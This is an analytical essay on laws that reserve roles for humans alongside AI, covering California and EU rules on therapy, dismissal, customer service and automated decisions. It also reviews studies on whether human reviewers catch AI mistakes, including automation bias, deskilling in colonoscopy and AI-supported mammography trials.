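The first phrase comes from a California State Senate press release about the bill, and the bill also contained other limits on AI. The change between the two versions of AB 1979 is more troubling. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April draft required providers to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of a decision support system, and that a professional used her own judgement when she approved a decision based on that output. The final text requires them only to take "reasonable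 steps" to ensure that she is able to use her judgement. A hospital could comply by providing an override button, even if nobody ever used it.

AB 1979 still forbids AI to perform licensed functions "independently", and a regulator could argue that an AI checked only by a one-minute glance is, in practice, working independently. The clinic would reply that a licensed psychologist approved every session. The statute does not define "independently", so a court may have to.

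"Personally verified" is better because it names an act that somebody can check. If a brief cites a case that does not exist, the lawyer clearly never looked it up. Clinical judgement cannot be checked this way, because a psychologist who agrees with the AI after careful thought clicks the same button as one who agrees without reading. A law for therapists would therefore do better to require things that leave evidence, such as meeting the client before treatment starts, reading the full transcript when the software flags a risk, and keeping to a limit on how many clients one person may sign for. For treatment where a human's presence matters, the Illinois approach is simpler, because a client knows whether a human was talking to her.

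Strict wording can also be unfair to the person who signs. If her employer bought the software and set her quota, punishing her for relying on it would put her licence at risk for the company's decisions. Under SB 903, a professional would not have faced discipline for a violation caused solely by a feature outside her control in a tool her employer required her to use, and the employer would have been responsible for deploying the tool lawfully. The veto removed that protection, along with AB 2575, a separate bill for clinicians who override software. Bihorac observes in Nonalgorithmic that naming the clinician as the one who keeps judgement doesn't settle what happens when using it means resisting a system that her institution bought and encouraged everyone to use.

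### Enforcement so far

AB 1979 does not take effect until January. If a physician violates it, one of the state's two medical boards can take away her licence. Clinics and hospitals hold no such licence, but the relevant board can seek a court order against them if the violation amounts to practising without a licence. The strongest penalty therefore falls on the doctor, who may have had less say than the finance department in the decision to buy the AI.

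California's regulators also have older powers that do not depend on any AI statute. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers, can fine someone up to $5,000 for unlicensed practice and order them to stop. Whether a software company "practises" is an open legal question, and boards with small staffs may hesitate to test it against a well-funded defendant. SB 903 as introduced would have added civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the final version relied on the boards' existing remedies.

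Lawyers answer to courts as well as a licensing body. A judge can sanction an attorney for an unverified citation, and her firm normally shares the blame. But if an opponent seeks sanctions, she has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing before the request can go to the court. This is a sensible way to get false citations out of the record, but it means that lawyers who are caught usually suffer only some embarrassment. AB 2148, the schools law, contains no penalty.

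In Illinois, the best-documented effects of the law are changes that companies such as Slingshot and Earkick made to what they offer. These changes came at little expense to the state, but they tell us little about how the law affects companies that ignore it. A state can also act without reserving a role for humans. In August 2025, the attorney general of Texas began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. He relied on consumer protection law, which covers false claims by any company but doesn't prevent a company from using a machine to do the work if it is honest about it.

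### Could Washington override the states?

All of these are state laws, and under the US Constitution a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Lawyers call this pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state regulation of AI, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1.

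President Trump then tried a different approach. His executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the states' laws stay in force unless Congress or a court displaces them. In late September, while Newsom was considering California's bills, leading AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed his preference for letting the industry regulate itself, according to WilmerHale. The firm still advised its readers in October on California's rules for the coming year, which suggests that its lawyers did not expect the rules to disappear soon.

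Some reserved roles would probably survive even a broad federal override. The 2025 moratorium contained exceptions for laws that treated AI like anything else, and the 2025 order directed the drafters not to override child safety rules or rules on states' own use of AI. AB 2148 defines who can work in a public school without mentioning AI, and it would be unusual for Congress to decide whom California employs. The rules for state university courses and public meetings also concern the state's own institutions.

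The Illinois Act and AB 1979 are more exposed to legal challenge because they single out AI by name and restrict private businesses. Their best defence is that states have long licensed professionals. A plain statute saying that only licensed humans may treat mental disorders would apply equally to chatbots and unqualified people, so it would be harder to attack as a regulation of AI. But it could not contain the detailed rules on permitted support, consent and review that law-abiding clinics use to know what they may do. A state that wants its law to survive in court may have to give up some of those rules.

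## Can the law guarantee a human decision, or a human to talk to?

A reserved role keeps a human in the work whether or not anyone asks for one. Legislators have also created two kinds of rights for people affected by the work. One guarantees that a human takes part in a decision about you, such as whether to dismiss you or lend you money. The other guarantees that you can reach a human when you ask. Each guarantee can fail people who need the other, because a manager can dismiss someone she has never spoken to, and an agent who answers the phone within a minute may have no power to change anything.

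### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

The best-known right to a human decision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. According to Cutter Consortium's *Explain Yourself*, the right is likely to cover most decisions about recruitment and employment, and decisions that affect access to finance, health care or education.

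In practice Article 22 works as a ban with three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. So if a customer has consented, a bank can let software refuse her a loan, provided a human will reconsider the refusal when she asks.

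The obvious way around the rule is to have an employee click "approve". Guidance that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 tries to prevent this. Under the guidance, human involvement has to be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a subtler way to avoid Article 22. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept secret how it weighted each factor. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank could have argued that the employee who handled the application had made it. If both arguments had succeeded, nobody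 would have owed the applicant Article 22's protections.

The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The ruling depends on how far the score determines the outcome in practice, so it could also cover a company that sells scores of employees to their employers. It is less clear whether it applies when a score matters a great deal but people depart from it fairly often, say in a third of cases.

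A person also loses Article 22's right to demand a human review later if a human is meaningfully involved from the start, because the decision then isn't solely automated. A hurried reviewer who does just enough to count as meaningfully involved may leave the person worse off than no reviewer at all.

### The UK's change and the EU's AI Act

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics, such as performance at work. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act puts into statute an idea that the EU mostly leaves to guidance and judges.

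However, a British company that fails the test faces a milder consequence. Unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, the company no longer needs one of the three exceptions. It can let software decide if it tells the person, lets her make her case, and provides human intervention and a way to contest the result. In effect, Britain has replaced a default ban with a right of appeal, which helps only people who use it. In the earlier example of 200 wrongful refusals, half of the people appealed, so no human would have looked at the other 100 cases.

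Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes a third approach by regulating the AI system. Makers of high-risk AI, which includes software for hiring, dismissal and credit scoring, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to defer to it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

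None of this requires a human to make each decision. An employer could comply by having a person on the loop, who steps in only in exceptional cases. But for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, Article 14 does require two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with limited exceptions.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the Council adopted the amending regulation on 29 June and that it took effect on 27 July. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 22 remains the main EU-wide protection for people turned down by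 software.

### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers a narrower set of decisions in more detail. Governor Newsom vetoed a predecessor, SB 7, in 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*, SB 947 was written to answer his objections, including one to "unfocused notification" rules. He signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

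The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars an employer from relying "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

Under SB 947, an employer that relied primarily on software in making a decision must also give the employee a separate written notice when it tells her the decision. The notice must disclose the reliance on software, confirm that a human reviewed the decision, and name a human she can contact, who need not be the person who decided. She can then ask for a description of her own data that the system used.

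SB 947 does not define "solely" or "primarily". This matters most for the notice, because an employer that believes it relied only partly on software doesn't have to send one, and the employee may never learn that software was involved. To reduce this problem, the law shifts the burden of proof once someone has shown in a case that an employer used such a system. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is probably the law's most useful clause, because it gives employers a reason to keep records of what their managers looked at.

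The penalty is only $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $30 of a manager's time, an employer that cares only about money would skip it unless the chance of a penalty exceeded 6%. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek court orders, punitive damages and legal fees, which may deter employers more. A company that breaches Article 22 risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

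### One dismissal under three tests

Suppose a warehouse uses software to score its packers. One packer should handle 100 items an hour, and the software has recorded 80 for three weeks, so it recommends dismissing her. In fact she packs 100, but her scanner misses one item in five. The outcome depends on what her manager does next and on which word the law uses:

| What the manager does | "Solely", read literally | "Primarily", under SB 947 | "Meaningful involvement", in the UK |
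|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the software sends the letter | Sole reliance, which California bans | Also unlawful, as nobody corroborated the score | None, so the packer can demand a human review |
| Clicks "approve" after 20 seconds | Arguably not sole reliance, since a human took part | Unlawful, as she corroborated nothing | Probably none, so the packer can demand a review |
| Checks the score against the scanner's log for ten minutes, then approves | Not sole reliance | Lawful, if the packer gets her notice | Unclear; it depends on whether the manager formed a view of her own and could have refused |
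| Also talks to the packer and learns about the scanner | Not sole reliance | The score is misleading, so the employer may not use it | Meaningful |

If a law banned only relying solely on automated decisions, and judges read it literally, it would do almost nothing, because an employer could comply by having someone take 20 seconds to click "approve". The European guidance avoids this by treating such a click as a token gesture that does not count as human involvement.

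The third row is more worrying. SB 947 lets the human corroborate a decision made with an automated decision system (ADS) by using the data "used to produce the ADS output". The scanner's log is such data, and it is missing the same items as the score. The manager would find that the two agree, and the packer would lose her job after a lawful review. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill, his office said it required "independent verification" (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026)), but the final text doesn't contain that phrase. It lists other evidence that a manager may use, including supervisors' evaluations, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. If legislators required at least one source that the software had not used, the manager would have a fair chance of learning about the missing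 items. Whether reviewers of AI recommendations catch such mistakes is a separate question.

The UK has the most demanding of the three tests, but a British employer that fails it can still dismiss the packer first and provide a human afterwards, when she has already lost her wages. Ordinary British employment law may protect her better, because many employees can challenge a dismissal that followed a poor investigation. California's rule applies before the dismissal, but most employees there work "at will", so an employer can usually dismiss them without giving a reason. A supervisor who dislikes the packer could therefore dismiss her without using any software, and SB 947 would not help her.

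### Fifteen minutes to reach a person

Newsom signed AB 1609, which guarantees customers contact with a human, two days before he signed SB 947. It applies from 1 January 2027 to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced the bill in January, he wanted customers to reach a live representative within five minutes. He said that Californians deserve "a real human who can understand their situation and help solve the problem" (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces Right to Human Customer Service Act*, 2026).

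The final law, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), gives businesses more time. They must offer a simple way to ask for a person during business hours on every platform where they provide customer service, and must recognise ordinary requests such as saying "agent". They must make a good faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give her a specific appointment within one business day. Once she reaches an agent, they must try to keep any single wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. They may not present a chatbot as human.

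The exemptions are wide. Hospitals are exempt for nearly everything they discuss with patients, including appointments and bills. Telephone and water companies are exempt where they comply with existing service rules. The definition of services leaves out those with a free option, so a streaming company with a free tier may owe nothing even to subscribers who pay. Credit bureaus and other consumer reporting agencies are exempt too. Companies that run background checks often fall into this group, so someone whom a background check wrongly flags, as happened to Catherine Taylor, might have no right under AB 1609 to speak to the company that made the mistake. (A separate federal law does let people dispute errors in such reports.)

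As a result, AB 1609 mostly protects contact with call-centre agents, the role where the case for keeping a human is weakest. A patient frightened about an operation has a better reason to want a person than a customer whose parcel is late, but only the customer has this right. A start-up selling counselling by chatbot would almost certainly be too small for the law to cover.

"Good faith effort" weakens the time limit further. A business meets the standard if it uses commercially reasonable practices that are "designed and intended to achieve compliance". It also has an excuse if an outage or an emergency prevented it from complying. So a customer who waits 40 minutes can't assume the business broke the law. Even if it did, she can't sue, because only public prosecutors can enforce the law. They can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A clearer standard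 would require businesses to connect, say, 90% of each month's requests on time. This would allow for bad days, and anyone with the records could check whether a business had complied.

AB 1609 also doesn't specify what the human must be able to do. A customer service agent has to be a natural person who provides service or support, but doesn't need the power to refund a charge or depart from what the software has told the customer. The statute therefore doesn't guarantee what Zbur wanted, which was a human who could help solve the problem.

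### The European right reported in July 2026

In July 2026 Irish news outlets reported a new right to talk to a human. The right is for people who buy financial products or services, as Hosford and Burne (2026) reported in *You now have a new legal right to speak to a human*. Wilson (2026), in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, wrote less accurately that "shoppers" would soon be able to insist on speaking to someone by phone, but the right does not cover purchases of ordinary goods such as shoes.

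The law behind the reports is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), on financial contracts made at a distance, such as online or by phone. The directive's measures apply across the EU from 19 June 2026, according to Matheson's *Ireland's new distance financial services rules*. Ireland's regulations followed about two weeks later.

When a company explains a financial contract through a chatbot, an automated adviser or a similar tool, the customer can ask for a human before she signs. The help must be free and available during business hours. After signing, she can ask only in justified cases, such as when she is in serious difficulty or is renewing the contract, and only if it doesn't unduly burden the company. The directive's preamble doesn't mention a time limit like California's 15 minutes.

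Even within finance, the right has large gaps. It is part of the directive's rules on explaining contracts, which do not apply where another EU law has its own rules on explanations. The preamble's examples are the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance sales. William Fry's *EU Distance Marketing Directive Transposed into Irish Law* calls the regime a "safety net". A person who buys car insurance from a chatbot may therefore have to look for this right in another law. According to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*, the EU's consumer credit law has its own right to human intervention.

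Article 22 also uses the phrase "human intervention", but there it means having a person reconsider a decision that software has made about you, whereas in the financial directive it means having a person explain a contract you are thinking of signing. A bank could therefore have someone explain a loan to you and still let software decide whether to refuse it.

The EU has no general right to reach a human at a company. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, suggested that any such right could apply only to contracts above a certain value, to limit costs for small firms. But a contract's value is a poor guide to how much someone needs help with it, since a cheap phone contract may be a person's only way to reach a doctor.

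### Staffing a right to human contact

If a large retailer receives 2,000 requests for a human in an hour and each takes an agent nine minutes, the 18,000 minutes of work would keep 300 agents busy for the whole hour. Requests arrive at random, so with exactly 300 agents a queue would soon build up. But a large call centre needs only slightly more agents than that to keep waits short. By a standard queueing formula, 317 agents would be enough for three-quarters of callers to get through at once, and the rest would wait about half a minute on average.

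Surges are more expensive to staff. If a delivery failure pushes requests up to 3,000 for one hour, 317 agents can handle only about 2,110 of them, and the last caller waits 25 minutes. The retailer would need 360 agents to keep that wait to 15 minutes and 416 to keep it to the five minutes that Zbur first proposed. *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), from the libertarian Reason Foundation, called the five-minute version "too rigid", and the complaint was fair for a business with unpredictable demand.

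The option to call back saves far more. If 2,000 requests come in during the busiest hour of a ten-hour day and 500 in each of the other nine, the retailer needs 300 agents in the busiest hour to answer everyone straight away. If it can give people appointments for quieter times, 98 agents can handle all 6,500 requests over the ten hours. A customer with a billing question may not mind waiting until the afternoon, but someone whose bank card has stopped working abroad will mind a great deal, so a better rule would set a shorter limit for urgent problems.

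### Why firms may discourage requests

With call-backs, the retailer's costs depend mainly on how many people ask for a human. If an agent costs $30 an hour, each nine-minute conversation costs $4.50. If the retailer discouraged half of the day's 6,500 customers from asking, it would save nearly $15,000 a day. That is more than AB 1609's highest penalty for a single violation, so the law's deterrent effect depends largely on whether violations are counted per customer or per policy, as with the Illinois therapy law.

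A company can discourage customers from talking to a human in many ways without refusing anyone. Its chatbot can ask a customer to describe the problem again before transferring her, or warn her that the wait is long. The company can also offer her an appointment in the middle of her working day, or put the link to a human in small grey type below a large button for the chatbot.

The firms that sell customer service software may share the motive. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that one of them, Zendesk, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This is fair to the retailer, which doesn't pay when the software fails. But because Zendesk earns nothing when a customer gets through to a person, it has a reason to design software that keeps customers from doing so.

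Fewer requests can also mean that the software is solving customers' problems. If a chatbot refunds a double charge in 30 seconds, the customer has no reason to ask for a person. A rule that punished companies whenever requests were low would therefore punish those with the best software. CalChamber (2026), which represents Californian businesses, lobbied to let automated systems try to solve a problem before a human has to take over. AB 1609 allows this until the customer asks for a person.

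European law has begun to address how companies design their screens. The financial directive requires member states to stop companies from manipulating customers through their online interfaces, and its preamble gives the example of making one choice more prominent than another. The grey link might well break that rule. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would extend a ban on deceptive design to every business with an online interface. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for the most widespread breaches. The European Parliament and the Council must still approve the proposal.

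### How a rule could detect it

AB 1609 doesn't require companies to record or report requests for a human, so it's hard to prove that a company discourages them. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have required companies to tell customers how long the wait would be and let them choose between text, email and phone. The final law doesn't include those requirements.

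The records would be easy to keep, because chatbots already produce transcripts. A company could log when each customer first asked for a person, how many times she had to repeat the request, when she reached someone, and whether she left before then. If the typical customer had to ask three times, a prosecutor would have good evidence that the feature wasn't simple.

Since a company might log requests selectively, the state should also test the service directly. Officials could make 400 requests in ordinary language at different times of day. If 40 led neither to a person within 15 minutes nor to an appointment, the true failure rate would be 10%, give or take three percentage points.

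Neither method finds the customers who gave up before they asked. Counting repeat calls doesn't find them either, because a customer who has given up doesn't call again and so looks like one whose problem was solved. An experiment would work better. The company could show a randomly chosen 1% of customers a prominent button that leads straight to a person, then ask them and the other customers a week later whether their problem was solved. If 30% of the first group talked to a person, compared with 10% of the rest, but both groups had their problems solved equally often, the chatbot was working as it should. If the rest had their problems solved less often, the usual design was keeping people from help they needed.

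The company could use the same survey to check whether the agents have any real authority. Among customers who disputed a charge, it would compare those who reached a person with similar customers who dealt only with the software. If the two groups got refunds equally often, either the software's decisions were already right or the agents couldn't change them. An auditor could find out which by reading a few dozen of the refused claims.

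## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

California's SB 947 and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act both rely on a person to notice when software is wrong. Psychologists doubted such arrangements long before they were applied to AI. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation: the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare emergency when they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the same thing is now happening to people who supervise AI agents.

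In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested human reviewers using the risk scores that American courts consult before a trial. They asked people recruited online to predict which defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they judged its accuracy poorly. The score also tended to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. Gaube and colleagues cite this work as evidence that human oversight can add its own errors and bias. The participants weren't judges, so the result shows only that a human check can fail in this way.

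### When review makes the results worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In over 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly the arrangement most oversight laws are written for.

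The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Adding the AI improved on people's work by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but adding people worsened the AI's results by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. One of the pooled studies found both patterns using the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI.

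As AI becomes more accurate, a reviewer can more easily add more errors than she corrects. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer catches 25 of its 50 errors. If she also overturns 3% of the correct answers, she adds about 28 new errors, and the total rises slightly. Now suppose a better model gets 990 cases right. If she still catches half the errors, she corrects only five cases, so she does more harm than good if she overturns more than about one in 200 of the correct answers.

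Like the earlier calculation about housing appeals, this counts every error as equally bad. Similarly, averages like those in the pooled experiments can't show whether people catch the rare mistakes that matter most.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. The same researchers' October 2026 update covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies were in the first analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations across 420 papers. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. That gap looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding and reading the papers. The researchers checked 30 at each stage, which they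 called a sanity check, so the update itself relies on the kind of arrangement it studies, with light human review of an AI's work.

The right comparison depends on why the human is there. If the law reserves a job for a licensed person, we should compare her work with and without AI, and AI usually helps. If she is there to catch the AI's mistakes, we should compare the pair with the AI alone, and the evidence is much less encouraging.

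Reviewers can also fail by ignoring good advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, now several generations old, scored 76%, while those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions, or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions.

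### Why people approve wrong answers

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect experts as well as beginners. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

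These numbers overstate the danger in a real clinic. The researchers invented the suggestions and made almost a third of them wrong, and no patient would suffer from a bad rating. The figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. But even radiologists with long experience followed many of the wrong suggestions.

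People can also be misled when an AI fails to give a warning. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases, once with AI prompts and once without. The typical reader found 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when working without the prompts, but 39% when working with them. The study was small and its cases included more AI errors than a clinic would see, but it bears directly on oversight because human review matters most when the AI misses a cancer.

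Someone who sees the AI's answer before forming her own view tends to anchor on it, staying close to that answer. A radiologist who had written down her own rating first would at least notice that she disagreed. People also anchor on each other. The same wrong advice impaired doctors' diagnoses about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Replacing the AI with a respected colleague might therefore not help much if the colleague was wrong as often.

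Approval fatigue comes from repeated requests for permission, which AI agents often make. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who keep approving these requests until they stop paying close attention. Software developers who supervise coding agents take understandable shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its automated tests.

Reviewers can have too little time to check an AI's work carefully, even when they want to. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred approaches that used their judgement, such as learning where the AI was weak or making sure borderline cases got fair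 marks.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could favour that style and make the next system's errors harder to notice. The prediction is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

### Do doctors lose the skill they need?

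Training, friction and more time can help only if the reviewer is able to spot the error when she tries. Deskilling would reduce that ability. To measure deskilling, researchers have to test how people perform after the AI is taken away.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and then used it on some dates but not others. This let Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compare colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the software arrived. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies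 and had 28 years' experience on average. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on the AI was partly to blame.

The drop of six percentage points could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 10.5. More importantly, the study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have changed between them. Zhou points out that the study didn't record how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. It is also unclear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were chosen at random. But more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, so the rate should have gone up. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, which suggests that the growths doctors missed were mostly less dangerous ones.

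A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted how often a doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres. Experienced doctors' rates in the three phases were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. After it was taken away, their rate was 36.3%, not significantly different from their starting rate.

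The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect could be a lapse in attention that ends once doctors know they will no longer have AI. But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

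In another reassuring result, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed this result. However, Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some deskilling.

Even if the Polish effect is real, patients may still be better off with the software. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. If doctors find adenomas in eight more patients per hundred with AI and in six fewer without it, patients gain overall if doctors use AI in more than about 43% of colonoscopies. This threshold is rough because the figures come from different hospitals. Some of the apparent benefit could also come from doctors in the comparison group having already lost skill,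 though nobody has shown this. The loss of skill matters more for oversight than for the average patient, because a hospital would rely on the doctor's own eye whenever the software failed.

### A trial in which radiologists with AI did better

The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either this standard reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, software assessed each mammogram first, sent it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them.

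Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who didn't have cancer, so screening with AI found more cancers without calling back a larger share of healthy women.

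The researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. If the radiologists had started overlooking whatever the AI missed, interval cancers should have become more common. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial didn't measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

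Under this arrangement, two radiologists read the mammograms most likely to show cancer, and radiologists spent less time on the others. Every mammogram still had at least one human reader, who could find a cancer that the software hadn't marked. The software's advice was also easy to check, which Sánchez suggests is why AI helps doctors in screening but didn't help them with difficult diagnoses. A radiologist can recheck a marked spot in seconds, but a doctor checking a fluently argued diagnosis has to do most of the reasoning herself. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results well.

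If this is right, a therapist would be much better at reviewing some kinds of AI work than others. When software flags a message in which a client mentions suicide, the flag is like a mark on a mammogram, because she can read the message and judge. A twelve-week treatment plan is more like the diagnosis. She could approve it in a minute, but to know whether it was right, she would have to understand the client nearly as well as if she had written it.

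In the Swedish trial, AI also replaced some of the radiologists' work. Their reading workload fell by 44%, from 2,000 readings per 1,000 women to about 1,120, which means the software took the place of the second radiologist for nearly nine women in ten. That may be an excellent trade when radiologists are scarce, but the trial doesn't prove that AI keeps people in their jobs.

It also can't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. In other areas of medicine, software already works without a specialist. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes, in which a system screening for eye disease on its own found 87.2% of cases and met the targets agreed in advance for US regulators. A similar trial in breast screening would show whether the human reader improves the results, though many women would understandably hesitate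 to join it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an overseer is effective if, and only if, she meets four conditions, which Faas and colleagues summarise. They are easier to understand when applied to the Nevada referee who has five minutes to review an AI's recommendation on an unemployment claim:

- **Causal power:** she can change the outcome. The referee has this, since she may revise the recommendation.
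- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough to recognise a mistake and correct it. Five minutes is probably too short to read a hearing transcript, so she may know only what the AI tells her.
- **Self-control:** she is in charge of her own actions, and isn't exhausted or drunk, for example. By her seventieth ruling of the day, the referee may no longer be paying attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job properly. If her office rewards her for the number of claims she closes, she has a reason not to look too hard.

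The list is useful because an employer can provide one condition and neglect the rest. For example, an override button gives the referee only causal power. The claim that the four conditions are enough is harder to test. The experienced radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had the power to disagree, and nothing suggests that they were careless. If we explain their mistakes by saying they must have lacked epistemic access, then we can only tell whether an overseer knows enough by seeing whether she catches the errors.

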